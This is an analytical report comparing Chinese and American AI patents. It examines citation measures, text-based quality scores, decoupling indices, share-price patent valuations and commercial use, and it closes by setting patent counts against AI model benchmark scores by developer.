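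The difference could help explain why Chinese AI patents include so many practical applications, but China's large manufacturing sector would produce the same result. Fang and colleagues cite research that found the two offices' examination standards broadly comparable, and no study has estimated how many AI patents either country would grant under the other's rules. CNIPA has since added ethical considerations to its AI guidelines, according to China IP Law Update. The additions are more likely to block particular uses of AI than to change the total number of patents much.

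### Patents, secrecy and publication

A company with a new AI method can patent it, keep it secret or publish it. The choice depends largely on whether competitors could discover the method and whether the company could tell if they were using it.

Patents suit features that customers can see, such as a new way of editing text in a chatbot, because a competitor could easily copy the feature and the owner would notice. A method for cleaning training data stays inside the company, so it is better suited to secrecy. A patent would disclose the method to competitors, who could then use it on their own servers without much risk of discovery. The method may also be out of date by the time an examiner approves the patent. If a court later threw out the patent as an abstract idea, the company would have revealed the method and lost its legal protection.

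Secrecy also has risks. Employees move to competitors, and a rival that develops the same method independently is free to use it and might even patent it.

Publishing a result prevents anyone else from patenting it. It also helps a laboratory recruit researchers who want credit for their work. In the United States, inventors can still file for a patent up to a year after publishing, but China allows this only in narrow circumstances, so a company that wants protection in both countries has to file before it publishes. Google, for example, filed for a US patent on the transformer in May 2017, published the research in June and received the patent in 2019.

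Other companies file mainly to defend themselves. A large portfolio discourages lawsuits, because a competitor that sues may be infringing some of the defendant's patents. It also helps companies negotiate cross-licenses, which let them use each other's patents. Dang and Motohashi cite research suggesting that Chinese companies built up portfolios partly because foreign companies were patenting more in China. One company's filings can therefore lead its competitors to file more, even if none of them expects to sue.

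In China, a company that keeps everything secret earns no points towards its tax cut, which makes secrecy more expensive. But one invention patent is enough for nearly all of the points. A company can therefore patent something minor and keep its best work secret, in which case its patents are a poor guide to what it can do.

### Applications written with AI

Language models can now draft much of a patent application from an engineer's notes, which makes filing cheaper and could raise the number of applications in any country. They could also produce many small variations on one idea. CNIPA's definition of irregular applications already covers those whose content is mainly generated at random by computer programs. It would not normally cover an application in which an engineer used AI to describe a real invention.

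Chinese filing totals show little sign of a surge so far. Invention applications from China grew by an average of 5.6% a year from 2020 to 2024 and by 6.2% in 2025. Utility models should be the easiest to produce in bulk, because they face only light checks, but applications for them fell by 17% in 2025. CNIPA's crackdown could be offsetting some growth, and AI may be replacing patent agents' work without increasing the number of filings.

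The effect would also take time to appear in the AI counts. Most applications filed in the second half of 2025 will become public in 2027, and many of the resulting grants will come later. Cheap drafting would raise the number of applications before it raised the number of grants, so a growing gap between the two would be an early sign of the effect if examination times and standards stayed the same.

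## What citations say about quality and the flow of knowledge

A patent on a trivial change adds as much to a national count as a patent that a whole industry later builds on. To tell the two apart, researchers often count forward citations, which are the citations a patent receives from later patents. American AI patents do much better than Chinese ones on this measure. But some of the gap comes from different citing habits, and heavily cited patents are not always good ones.

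### The American lead in citations

Stanford HAI traced the citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, counting each patent family once.

| Origin of the cited patent | Share of all forward citations | Patents that remain uncited |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 51.9% | 19% |
| China | 29.8% | 44% |
| Japan | 6.9% | 32% |
| South Korea | 4.8% | 42% |
| Europe | 4.2% | 35% |
| Rest of the world | 2.5% | 44% |

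American patents also tend to receive their first citation sooner. If citations are a fair sign of usefulness, later inventors found most American AI patents useful, but little more than half of Chinese ones.

Stanford HAI contrasts the 51.9% with the United States' 12.1% share of AI patents, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. The 12.1% is for 2024 alone, and patents granted that year have had almost no time to be cited. The American share was 42.8% in 2015, and patents from that period have had about a decade to be cited. Because most of China's AI patents are recent, its share of citations would probably rise over the next few years even if the quality of its patents stayed the same.

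Age has less effect on the comparison of uncited patents, because Stanford HAI compares patents at the same number of years after publication. The early Chinese patents even had an advantage, because Chinese patenting grew so fast that many later domestic patents could have cited them. The difference between 19% and 44% is therefore better evidence of an American lead than the difference in total citations.

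### Different habits and duties

In every country, patents mostly cite other patents from the same country. Because of this home bias, the number of citations a country's patents receive depends heavily on how many they make.

Suppose the United States and China each have 100 equally good patents. Each American patent cites ten earlier patents, each Chinese patent cites four, and 80% of each country's citations go to domestic patents. American patents then receive 880 citations (800 from home and 80 from China), and Chinese patents receive 520 (320 from home and 200 from the United States). Different citing habits alone make the American total 1.7 times the Chinese one, the same ratio as in Stanford HAI's data. In the real data, China probably has more patents than the United States, which would make the gap per patent wider. Citing habits would then have to differ more than in this example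 to explain all of it.

Citing habits differ between the two countries, partly for legal reasons. Applicants in the United States have a "duty of candor", which requires them to disclose any earlier work they know to be relevant. A court can refuse to enforce a patent if the applicant deliberately hid such work, so cautious attorneys list anything that might be relevant. China has no equally strict duty, and its examiners supply most of the citations.

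Higham, de Rassenfosse and Jaffe (2021), in *Patent Quality*, studied 634,003 US patents granted from 2001 to 2004 and counted citations from applicants and examiners separately. Over ten years, excluding companies' citations to their own patents, these patents received an average of 6.5 citations from later applicants and 3.4 from examiners, so applicants supplied about two-thirds of the total. Half of the patents in the study listed no more than one earlier patent from the applicant, but a small number listed so many that the average was 7.2. The maximum was 747.

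If applicants also supplied two-thirds of the citations to American AI patents and none of those to Chinese ones, removing their citations would cut the American figure from 51.9 to about 18, well below China's 29.8. This is an extreme case, since US applicants supply many of the citations to Chinese patents, and those would be removed too. But it shows that the duty to disclose could account for a large part of the American lead. Counting only examiners' citations would make the comparison fairer but still imperfect, because examiners also vary in how readily they cite earlier work.

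### Do citations measure quality?

Higham and colleagues tested whether four common measures of patent quality identify the same patents: citations from applicants, citations from examiners, the rise in the owner's share price when the patent was granted, and whether the owner paid to keep the patent in force for its full term. For the first three, they defined a high-quality patent as one in the top 10%. They then matched patents that did well on one measure with patents that did not, using similar text and the same examining group and year, and checked whether the first set also did better on the other measures.

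Applicant and examiner citations agreed most closely. Patents that applicants cited heavily were usually cited heavily by examiners too, so the duty to disclose does not make citation counts meaningless within the United States. Renewal overlapped a little with every other measure, but the share-price measure barely overlapped with citations. Higham and colleagues do not conclude that share prices or citations are the wrong measure, since a patent can be important to later inventors without earning its owner much.

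They also found that the traits associated with high scores vary across technologies. In lasers, for example, patents that drew heavily on science tended to receive fewer citations, but their owners kept them longer. Citation counts can therefore support a claim that later patents cite one group of patents more than another, but a claim about quality in general needs other evidence too.

In China the link between citations and other signs of quality seems to be even weaker. Boeing and colleagues cite three studies that tested it. One found no correlation between a patent's citations and its price at auction. Another found that citations were related to a company's productivity only for patents with more than ten claims. The third used the search reports that accompany international applications, and found that a company's research spending was related to its citations from abroad but not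 to those from within China. If domestic citations are such a poor measure of quality, a low number of them is weak evidence that Chinese patents are bad.

### Measuring quality from the text

Boeing and colleagues avoided citations by comparing what patents say. Like the FGYZ classifier, their language model turned the abstract of each application in China into a list of numbers, in this case 768. The similarity of two patents depends on how closely their lists match, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then scored each patent's importance:

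log importance = average similarity to patents filed in the next three years − average similarity to patents filed in the previous three years

The comparison covers only patents in the same broad technical section, of which there are eight. A patent scores well if it differs from earlier work and later patents resemble it.

Boeing and colleagues checked the score against grant decisions on almost a million applications from 2010. An application that scored one standard deviation higher in importance was about five percentage points more likely to be granted, so the score is only loosely related to examiners' decisions.

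Average importance rose from 1997 to 2002, fell until 2010 and then rose again. The fall coincided with the spread of patent subsidies, but applicants based outside China, who had little to gain from the subsidies, contributed nearly half of it. Private Chinese companies contributed most to the recovery between 2010 and 2015. This is evidence against the view that China's patents simply got worse as their number grew.

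The score rewards patents in any growing field, which is a weakness when it is applied to AI. Suppose an AI patent has a similarity of 0.8 to other AI patents and 0.3 to everything else in its section. If AI's share of the section rises from 5% before the patent to 20% after it, the patent's average similarity rises from 0.325 to 0.40. The patent would look important even if nobody had read it.

The results also compare Chinese patents only with earlier Chinese patents. Boeing and colleagues did measure how closely later US patents resembled patents filed in China, and found only a slight increase in similarity from 2004 onwards. They suggest scoring US patents by the same method as a next step. Without those scores, the text-based evidence can show that Chinese patents improved after 2010, but not that they caught up with American ones.

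### Do private companies in China build on state-sector patents?

Fang and colleagues use citations to test another common criticism, that China's universities and state-owned enterprises produce worthless patents to meet official targets. They reason that private companies would not cite patents that contained nothing useful.

As in their tests of the classifier, they adjust for size by dividing each type of owner's share of private companies' citations by its share of all patents. They then rescale the three results to add up to 1.

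| Owner of the cited patent | Private companies' AI patents | Private companies' other patents | If citing were neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | 0.467 | 0.506 | 0.333 |
| State-owned enterprises | 0.321 | 0.287 | 0.333 |
| Universities and research institutes | 0.212 | 0.207 | 0.333 |

Fang and colleagues add the two state-sector figures for AI, 0.321 and 0.212, to get 0.533. Because the total is more than 0.467, they conclude that private companies are more likely to build on state-sector patents than on those of other private companies.

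Adding the two state-sector scores is a mistake because the total depends on how many groups the state sector is split into. The scores are already adjusted for size, so with neutral citing each of the three types of owner would score 0.333, and the two state-sector groups would total 0.667. The actual total is lower, at 0.533. If Fang and colleagues had split the state sector into three groups, neutral citing would have given a total of 0.75, with no change in anyone's behaviour.

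The correct way to combine the two groups is to average them, giving more weight to the one with more patents. Whatever the weights, the average must lie between 0.212 and 0.321, well below 0.467. On a scale that compares two groups, where 0.5 is neutral, private patents would score between 0.59 and 0.69. Private companies in China therefore favour private patents.

Part of the argument still holds. Patents from state-owned enterprises score 0.321, only just below neutral, and they score higher in AI than in other fields, which would be surprising if they were worthless. University patents score noticeably lower. But if examiners added most of the citations, the scores reflect which patents examiners considered relevant more than which ones companies learned from.

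Fang and colleagues have stronger evidence when they compare universities. American research institutions score 0.898 for citing patents from other research institutions and 0.102 for citing those from companies, a ratio of almost nine to one. Chinese research institutions score 0.596 for citing each other, 0.233 for citing state-owned enterprises and 0.171 for citing private companies, so their preference for academic patents is at most 3.5 to one over either type of company. By this measure, academic patents are more closely connected to industry in China than in the United States.

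### Citations between the two countries

Stanford HAI compares raw numbers of citations and reports that US filings cite Chinese patents frequently, while Chinese filings cite US patents far less. Fang and colleagues adjust the numbers and conclude that Chinese AI inventors rely more heavily on American technology than Americans do on Chinese technology. These findings can both be right because the measures differ.

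The adjustment follows earlier work by Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*. For Chinese patents in a given year, the formula is

p(China→US) = (citations to US patents / US patents available) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents / Chinese patents available)

The "available" patents are all those each office had granted before that year. The formula for US patents, p(US→China), swaps the two countries. A value of 1 means that an available foreign patent is as likely to be cited as an available domestic one, and a value below 1 means that it is less likely to be cited.

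Suppose there are 1,000 American and 500 Chinese patents available, and that new patents make the following citations:

| | New Chinese patents | New US patents |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to US patents | 300 | 3,600 |
| Citations to Chinese patents | 300 | 400 |

In raw numbers, Americans cite Chinese patents more (400 times) than the Chinese cite American ones (300 times). After the adjustment, the order is reversed:

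p(China→US) = (300/1,000) ÷ (300/500) = 0.50

p(US→China) = (400/500) ÷ (3,600/1,000) = 0.22

The raw US number is higher because US patents contain so many citations of every kind. Only a tenth of those citations go to China, whereas half of the citations in Chinese patents go to the United States. The adjusted measure is better for judging reliance, because a country that cites everything more often does not necessarily depend more on foreign work.

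Fang and colleagues' findings are narrower than their conclusion. They find that Chinese AI patents cite American patents more intensively than other Chinese patents do, and that American AI patents cite Chinese patents less intensively than other American patents do. Both findings compare AI with other technologies within one country. They would be true if the Chinese index were 0.10 for AI and 0.08 for other technologies, while the American index were 0.12 for AI and 0.15 for other technologies. In that case, the United States would rely more on China than China does on the United States.

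The conclusion also holds only if the Chinese index for AI is higher than the American one. Fang and colleagues show the two levels only as lines on charts. The Chinese index is probably higher, because an early version of Han and colleagues' study, *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling, Innovation, and Firm Performance* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2020), found that the Chinese index for all technologies was higher in 2000, 2009 and 2019.

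The adjustment can also go too far. Suppose China grants another 500 patents that nobody ever cites, doubling the number available to 1,000. The citations stay the same, but the Chinese index doubles to 1.0 and the American one halves to 0.11. China would appear far more dependent on the United States only because it had granted more uncited patents. This is a real risk because incentives probably added many weak patents to China's total. Han and colleagues tested for it by using only the Chinese patents that owners had renewed at least three times, and found similar trends.

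American patents may also receive more citations because more Chinese engineers read English than American engineers read Chinese. Han and colleagues argue that this effect should be limited because examiners in both countries have to search foreign patents, and those at the USPTO can request translations. A constant language advantage would not explain changes over time either.

### Are the two countries decoupling?

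Politicians and analysts use "decoupling" for the separation of the American and Chinese technology industries. Han and colleagues built two measures from the same pair of indices:

decoupling = 1 − [p(China→US) + p(US→China)] / 2

China's dependence = p(China→US) − p(US→China)

Decoupling is 1 if neither country's patents cite the other's and 0 if nationality makes no difference to which patents are cited. Dependence is positive if China relies more on the United States than the United States relies on China.

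In the invented example above, decoupling would be 0.64 and China's dependence 0.28. Actual decoupling between the United States and China was much higher, averaging 0.93 in the early version of the study, compared with 0.51 between the United States and the European Union. The two indices for the United States and China therefore averaged about 0.07, so an available patent from the other country was only about 7% as likely to be cited as a domestic one.

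Decoupling has fallen from that high level. In a summary of the published study, Han, Jiang and Mei (2026) report that the two countries' patents became steadily more integrated from 2000 to 2021. China's dependence rose until about 2009 and then declined. The decline is more convincing than the rise, because a surge in rarely cited Chinese patents would have pushed the dependence measure up. The same surge could have produced some of the apparent integration, since in the example it would cut decoupling from 0.64 to 0.44.

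Fang and colleagues misdescribe these results. They write that Han and colleagues found a hump-shaped pattern in integration, which strengthened in the early 2000s and weakened more recently, and contrast this with their own finding that citations between the two countries have kept rising. Han and colleagues actually found the hump in China's dependence. The two studies mostly agree on integration, although the early version noted possible signs of decoupling from 2018, but the period was too short to be sure.

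Boeing and colleagues' finding that Chinese patentees have greatly reduced their dependence on foreign knowledge since the early 2000s is also consistent with a rising adjusted index. They measured the share of citations that go to patents registered abroad, which has fallen steadily for every type of Chinese owner. Suppose Chinese patents send 80 of every 100 citations to the United States when 1,000 American and 100 Chinese patents are available. Later they send only 50, but by then 1,500 American and 1,000 Chinese patents are available. The American share has dropped from 80% to 50%, yet the index has risen from 0.40 to 0.67 because there are now so many more Chinese patents to cite. The falling share shows that China has more technology of its own to draw on, without showing that Chinese inventors have stopped paying attention to American work.

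AI may be more separate than these totals suggest. Han and colleagues examined ten high-tech fields up to 2019 and found that neural networks, cloud computing and self-driving cars were among the most decoupled. China's dependence also fell more steeply in new fields like these than in older ones such as semiconductors. But Fang and colleagues find that Chinese reliance on American patents is especially strong in AI. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Fang and colleagues define AI much more broadly than neural networks, and their low American index for AI would itself produce a high decoupling score.

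We can learn little from these figures about the latest restrictions on technology, because the most recent data end in 2023. Studies of earlier US sanctions find mixed effects. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, in *Technological Decoupling*, find that sanctions reduced both the number and the quality of the targeted Chinese companies' patents, mainly because those companies collaborated less with inventors in the United States. The sanctions did less harm to companies that already had many patents. Han and colleagues also find that targeted companies innovated less, but that companies whose patents the targeted sectors build on became more productive and did more original research.

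Decoupling may itself raise China's patent count. Han and colleagues find that Chinese companies in more decoupled fields obtain more patents but have lower profits, productivity and stock market valuations, while American companies are hardly affected. They call this "reinventing the wheel". A company that cannot easily learn from or license an American method may have to develop its own version, which it can patent if it is different enough. The extra patents would then reflect real research, but some of that research would have gone into problems that others had already solved.

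## What AI patents are worth commercially

A company can gain more patents without becoming more profitable. A single patent is hard to price because most owners neither sell nor license theirs, so economists often estimate the value of patents from share prices. Fang and colleagues use this approach to argue that AI patents are worth more than other patents in both the United States and China.

### Estimating a patent's value from a share price

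The USPTO issues patents on Tuesdays. News of a patent that will bring in extra profit should raise the owner's share price. In November 2001, Amazon received a patent on using shoppers' electronic carts to recommend products, and its shares rose by 34% in two days, adding $900 million to the company's value. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, searched news reports for another likely cause of the rise and found none.

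Few grants have such a visible effect. Kogan and colleagues collected 1.8 million US patents that listed companies received between 1926 and 2010. For each one they measured the company's return over the three days from the grant, minus the return of the whole market. The median was slightly negative, at −0.09%, and the returns varied so much that other news hid the effect of a typical patent. To separate the two, they used a statistical filter:

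patent return = δR + √δ × σ × φ(x) / Φ(x), where x = √δ × R / σ

R is the company's three-day return above the market, and σ is the typical size of price movements unrelated to the patent. The standard normal distribution has density φ and cumulative probability Φ. The signal-to-noise ratio, δ, measures how much of the movement comes from patents. Kogan and colleagues estimated it at 0.0145 by comparing grant days with other days, so nearly all of the movement is unrelated to patents.

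They then convert the patent return into dollars:

value per patent = (patent return × company's market value) / (0.44 × number of patents granted that day)

The 0.44 corrects for what investors already expected. About 56% of patent applications succeeded in the 1990s, so the share price should already include 56% of a patent's value before the grant, and the grant should add only the remaining 44%.

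Suppose a company worth $10 billion receives five patents on one Tuesday and its shares beat the market by 2%. If σ is 4%, the filter gives a patent return of 0.395%, or $39.5 million. Dividing by 0.44 gives about $90 million, or $18 million per patent. In the table, one or two of these numbers change at a time.

| Company's market value | Return above the market | Patents granted that day | Estimated value per patent |
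|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | +2% | 5 | $18 million |
| $10 billion | −2% | 5 | $17 million |
| $100 billion | +2% | 5 | $180 million |
| $100 billion | +2% | 50 | $18 million |

The estimate depends much more on the company's size than on how its share price moves. A difference of four percentage points in the share price movement changes the estimate by about 6%, while a company ten times as large with the same number of patents gets an estimate ten times as high. The estimate stays positive even when the shares fall, because the method assumes that no patent has a negative value.

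The estimates contain some real information. Companies with more valuable patents by this measure grow faster over the next five years. Patents with higher estimates also tend to receive more citations later, and that link disappears when Kogan and colleagues replace the grant dates with random ones. The dollar amounts are less reliable. The median estimate is $3.2 million per patent in 1982 prices, whereas inventors in a European survey put the minimum selling price of about 68% of their patents below €1 million.

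### The AI premium

Fang and colleagues take their values for American patents from Kogan and colleagues, and apply the same method to listed Chinese companies to value Chinese patents. In both countries, AI patents in all seven AI fields are worth more on average than other patents. The gap is widest in machine learning, planning and language processing in the United States, and in language processing, knowledge processing and computer vision in China.

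The average estimated value of AI patents is lower in China, but this is weak evidence that the patents are worse. A company with a lower market value gets a lower estimate for its patents even if its shares react by the same percentage, and Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to market size and capitalisation. They give American values in 1982 dollars and Chinese values in 1990 yuan, so readers can't compare the two charts directly.

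Fang and colleagues argue that the premium is hard to explain if Chinese companies file patents only to collect subsidies. Investors would then have little reason to value AI patents more than others. China's tax programme, for example, gives an AI patent the same points as any other invention patent. A real premium would therefore suggest that at least some Chinese AI patents protect something investors expect to be profitable.

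The argument has to rest on the difference between AI patents and other patents, because the method would give even a worthless patent a positive value. Even a genuine rise in the share price wouldn't show that the invention itself is valuable. The price could rise because the patent helps the company qualify for a tax cut, which increases its after-tax profits whether or not anyone uses the invention.

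### How much of the premium comes from the companies

AI patents could also look valuable because large companies own them. In Kogan and colleagues' data, citations, technology class and grant year together explain 20.5% of the variation in estimated values. Adding the company's size raises this to 70.7%. IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which all have very large market values, hold many of the American AI patents.

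Fang and colleagues compare simple averages and describe no adjustment for company size or grant year. Grant year matters because AI patents are newer on average than other patents, and the largest technology companies are worth far more today than their counterparts were in the 1980s.

*The Value of AI Innovations in Non-IT Firms* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1.6 million US patents granted from 2001 to 2023 to listed companies outside the software industry. It combines the USPTO's AI labels with patent values calculated using Kogan and colleagues' method. The average AI patent was worth $17.58 million, compared with $12.20 million for all patents in the sample. Since 14.6% of the patents concerned AI, the others must have averaged about $11.3 million.

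| AI patents compared with other patents | AI premium |
|---|---|
| All companies together, simple averages | about 56% |
| In the same industry and year | 19.6% |
| In the same technology class and year | 13.7% |
| In the same industry, technology class and year | 6.6% |
| In the same company and year | 0.4% |

The second, third and fourth rows also adjust for company size, share volatility and research spending. Most of the 56% therefore comes from differences between the companies, industries and technologies in which AI patents are common. If the same is true in China, the premium that Fang and colleagues report could mostly reflect who owns the patents.

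The 0.4% in the last row is probably too low. The method divides each day's total equally among the company's patents, so if IBM receives patents on a neural network and a cable clip on the same day, both get the same value. *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2024) points out that the method also assumes all of a company's patents in a given year come from a single distribution of values. Researchers who use it to compare two groups of patents have therefore already assumed that the groups are equal on average. If the groups differ, the estimates understate the gap.

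Arora and colleagues therefore advise against using these values to compare groups of patents, and caution against using them to compare companies or industries. They suggest analysing the unfiltered returns or estimating a separate distribution for each group. Both work best when companies often receive one kind of patent without the other, but a company like IBM probably receives AI patents almost every week. In four tests that did not involve AI, the unfiltered returns gave larger gaps than the original method. The alternatives confirmed three earlier findings but gave mixed results on whether research done abroad produces more valuable patents. A better method could therefore show a larger AI premium or fail to confirm it.

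Chen and colleagues also found that when the value of a company's new AI patents was one standard deviation higher, its gross margin was about 0.3 percentage points higher the next year. The average margin was 39%, so the association is modest, and companies that are doing well for other reasons may also patent more AI. Still, it is some evidence that American AI patents accompany commercial success.

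They also found that computer vision was the only AI field with no premium in the United States, although its premium was among the largest in Fang and colleagues' Chinese results. Chinese demand for surveillance and factory inspection could explain the difference, and so could the size of the companies that own vision patents. Fang and colleagues could test the second explanation by adding company size to their Chinese comparison.

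### Owners without a share price

Stanford SCCEI states that the premium extends to patents held by China's universities and state-owned enterprises. Fang and colleagues make a similar claim in their June 2026 summary, writing that Chinese AI patents capture meaningful innovation "even when produced by non-market institutions". The share-price evidence cannot support either claim, because universities have no shares, and Fang and colleagues give no separate values for the state-owned enterprises that do. They acknowledge in their paper that share prices cannot directly reveal the value of patents with unlisted owners, so they use citations instead. They report that private companies in China cite state-sector patents more readily than one another's, but that result depends on adding the scores of two groups of owners instead of averaging them.

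Fang and colleagues' estimates leave out important patent owners. Of the ten largest owners of Chinese AI patents in their ranking, five are universities and two, Huawei and State Grid, are unlisted companies. The other three, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, are listed in Hong Kong or New York. Fang and colleagues do not name the stock exchanges they used, but if they used only those in mainland China, their estimates leave out all ten.

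### Patents in use

CNIPA surveys patent owners about whether they use their patents. In its 2025 survey, companies reported putting 54% of their invention patents into industrial use (Gu, *去年我国企业发明专利产业化率达54%*, People's Daily, 2026), up from 44.9% in 2020 (*China vigorously pursues transformation, industrialization of patents*, Xinhua, 2025). Companies kept about a third of the unused patents as technology for later use.

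These figures cover all technologies, and the survey probably overstates how useful patents are. CNIPA drew its sample of 40,000 patents from those still in force at the end of 2024, according to *国家知识产权局办公室关于开展2025年全国专利调查工作的通知* (2025), so it left out patents that owners had already abandoned. The 2025 survey also covered only companies. When CNIPA included other owners in 2020, the overall rate was 34.7%, according to the Chinese legal site ciplawyer.cn.

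Whether a patent is in use is also a poor guide to its technical merit. In the 2024 survey, 54.9% of utility models were in use, slightly more than the 53.3% of companies' invention patents, even though CNIPA checks utility models only lightly. A simple bracket that fits a product already on sale is easier to use than a new way of training a neural network.

Gu reports an average income of 8.72 million yuan, or roughly $1.2 million, for each invention patent in use. This is hard to believe as a patent's annual income. Chinese companies own about 4.25 million valid invention patents. If 54% of them each earned that much annually, the total would be about 20 trillion yuan. China's patent-intensive industries together added 18.04 trillion yuan to the economy in 2024, according to China IP Law Update's *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Releases the 2025 Statistical Monitoring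 Report* (2026). Companies may be reporting income over several years, or the whole sales of a product that uses a patent, in which case the sales of a phone that uses 50 patents could be counted 50 times.

Industries with many patents accounted for 13.38% of China's GDP, compared with 24% in the United States. This suggests that they play a larger part in the American economy, but the figures include everything these industries produce, whether or not a patent protects it.

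At Chinese universities and research institutes, many more patents look promising than reach the market. *China Completes Patent Screening at Universities, Research Institutions to Enhance Commercialization* (2026) reports that CNIPA reviewed over 1.3 million of their patents and judged 680,000 to have strong commercial potential. CNIPA then put the owners in touch with 460,000 companies. About 80,000 patents entered the market over three years, roughly 6% of the number reviewed.

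### Sales, licences and renewals

A buyer's willingness to pay for a patent should be better evidence of its commercial value than its owner's answer to a survey. China recorded 1.458 million patent transfers and licences between 2023 and 2025, according to the Securities Times report *三年八万件高校和科研机构发明专利落地产业化* (Guo, 2026). However, companies can also buy patents to earn points towards a tax cut, and these records do not separate those purchases from purchases made for the technology.

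Bank lending is also limited evidence of what patents are worth. Chinese banks lent 297.9 billion yuan against intellectual property in 2025 to 28,700 borrowers, an average of about 10 million yuan each. The banks may not have relied on patents alone, because the government promotes these loans and intellectual property also includes trademarks.

Foreign customers have no interest in Chinese tax points, so their payments are more convincing evidence of commercial value. China's receipts from foreign use of its intellectual property grew by 26.3% in 2025, while its receipts and payments together grew by 6.7% to 425.35 billion yuan. Guo does not give the two amounts separately, but the growth rates imply that receipts made up no more than about 30% of the total, unless payments to foreigners fell that year. China would then have paid foreign owners at least 2.3 times what it earned from abroad.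 These flows cover all technologies and include other rights, such as trademarks and copyright, so they do not show how much foreigners pay for Chinese AI.

Another test of a patent's value is whether its owner keeps paying the renewal fees. In 2001 IBM patented a system for reserving a place in the queue for an aeroplane toilet. Later patents cited it 21 times, which put it in the top 20% for its year, but IBM let it lapse by not paying the fees. The share-price method also gave this patent a low value.

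It is too early to learn much from renewals of Chinese AI patents. By Fang and colleagues' count, CNIPA granted 28% of its 2010–2023 AI patents in 2023, and their owners have had little time to decide whether they are worth keeping. Policy may also distort that decision, because patents kept for more than ten years count towards the government's "high-value" target.

### What a Chinese patent can stop

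If the imaginary Beijing firm had patented its speech-recognition method only in China, the carmaker in Michigan could read the published patent, build the method into cars in Detroit and sell them to Americans without paying the firm anything. The firm could not get a US patent a few years later, because by then its own published application would prevent it.

The Chinese patent would matter if the carmaker had a factory in Shanghai. Chinese law lets a patent owner stop others from making or selling the patented product in China, so the owner could block production even if every car went to the United States. American companies that manufacture electronics in China face the same risk. An American laboratory that trains and runs its models elsewhere, and has no customers in China, faces much less risk from Chinese patents.

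MUFG argues that Chinese inventions have a "low ceiling" on their global commercial potential because Chinese applicants rarely file abroad. This overstates the effect, because a company doesn't need a foreign patent to sell its product in another country. Without one, it can't stop local competitors from copying the invention, but that limits its profits more than its sales. It may also need a licence if someone else has patented part of the product there.

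Even a single patent can support a claim for a large sum. In 2020 the Shanghai company Xiao-i sued Apple in China for 10 billion yuan, alleging that the voice assistant Siri infringed its Chinese patent on a chatbot system. The patent threatened Apple's business in China but did not cover iPhones made and sold elsewhere. In the United States, the small company Singular Computing sought up to $1.67 billion from Google over patents on computer chips for AI, and Google settled in January 2024 on undisclosed terms. Neither company needed a large portfolio to sue, and the amounts depended on how widely the defendant used the technology.

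### When a large portfolio helps

The number of patents matters more in negotiations, where a company can threaten to use many at once. Suppose each patent has an independent 1% chance of being valid and covering something in a rival's products. The chance that at least one meets both conditions is about 10% with ten patents and 95% with 300 (1 − 0.99^300). The rival would have to pay lawyers to study every patent, so it may prefer to buy a licence or offer its own patents in exchange, even if most of the 300 are weak.

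This calculation assumes that each patent succeeds or fails independently. If the 300 patents cover small variations on one idea, a single earlier publication could invalidate nearly all of them. A portfolio of minor variations is therefore less threatening than a portfolio of the same size that covers distinct ideas.

Bargaining power also depends on what the other side has to lose. A large portfolio is no defence against a company that owns patents but sells no products, because there is nothing to countersue over. Chinese patents are useless against an opponent with no business in China, but if the opponent does business there, they can help even in a dispute about American sales. A Chinese phone maker sued by an American company in Texas, for example, could sue in Shenzhen over products that the American company makes there.

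## Patent counts compared with the performance of AI models

A large patent portfolio can help a company in a dispute even if its technology is mediocre. But patent totals bear little relation to how well AI models score in outside tests, either among companies or between the United States and China. This comparison is easier to make than it used to be because outside testers now measure many models directly.

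### Patents and scores by developer

The table below covers ten leading developers. The patent column gives WIPO's count of each developer's generative AI patent families published from 2014 to 2025. The data on notable models come from Stanford HAI, which uses a list of models that the research group Epoch AI selects by hand. A model qualifies if, for example, it advances the state of the art, has historical importance or attracts many citations.

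The last two columns measure performance. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into its Intelligence Index. Arena is a website where people compare answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports Arena's ratings for 16 to 22 November 2026.

| Developer | Generative AI patent families | Notable models, 2025 | Intelligence Index | Arena rating |
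|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 35 (all filings) | 19 | 57 | – |
| Anthropic | under 350 | 7 | 58 | 1,503 |
| Google (Alphabet) | 1,083 | 12 | 50 | 1,527 |
| Meta | under 350 | 3 | 44 | 1,511 |
| DeepSeek | under 350 | 4 | 32 | – |
| Alibaba | 805 | 11 | – | 1,484 |
| Tencent | 2,702 | 0 or 1 | – | – |
| Baidu | 1,902 | 1 | – | – |
| Moonshot | under 350 | 3 | 46 | 1,488 |
| Zhipu | under 350 | 3 | 32 | 1,482 or less |

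WIPO names only the 25 largest owners. The last, Sony, has 349 patent families, so a developer missing from the list has at most 349. The index scores date from late October 2026, except Meta's, which Artificial Analysis published in November. The DeepSeek and Zhipu scores come from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest index scores and small patent portfolios. Tencent and Baidu have the most patents of the ten companies but at most two notable models between them in 2025. Google has many patents and many notable models, so patenting heavily does not prevent a company from building strong models.

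Some of the mismatch comes from the age of the patents. Patent offices had published 77% of Tencent's patent families by the end of 2023, so Tencent filed most of them before ChatGPT existed. Many generative AI patents from that period concern generative adversarial networks, an older technique for making images in which one neural network produces fakes and another is trained to detect them.

Patent counts still do not match model performance when older patents are left out. In 2024 and 2025 Alphabet published 640 patent families, Tencent 628 and Baidu 668. Yet Google's models hold the top three places on Arena, while Tencent and Baidu hardly appear among the notable models.

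Independent scores for Tencent are scarce, so its models could be better than its absence from these lists suggests. One of the few comparisons is *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work from Surge AI, a company that sells training data. An attempt passes only if it scores at least 95% on the grading criteria. Tencent's Hy4 Preview passed on 1.6% of attempts, compared with 10.8% for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. DeepSeek's model passed on 1.2%, Zhipu's on 0.4%, and Moonshot's and Alibaba's on none. Differences of a point or two on such a hard test are too small to rank the Chinese companies.

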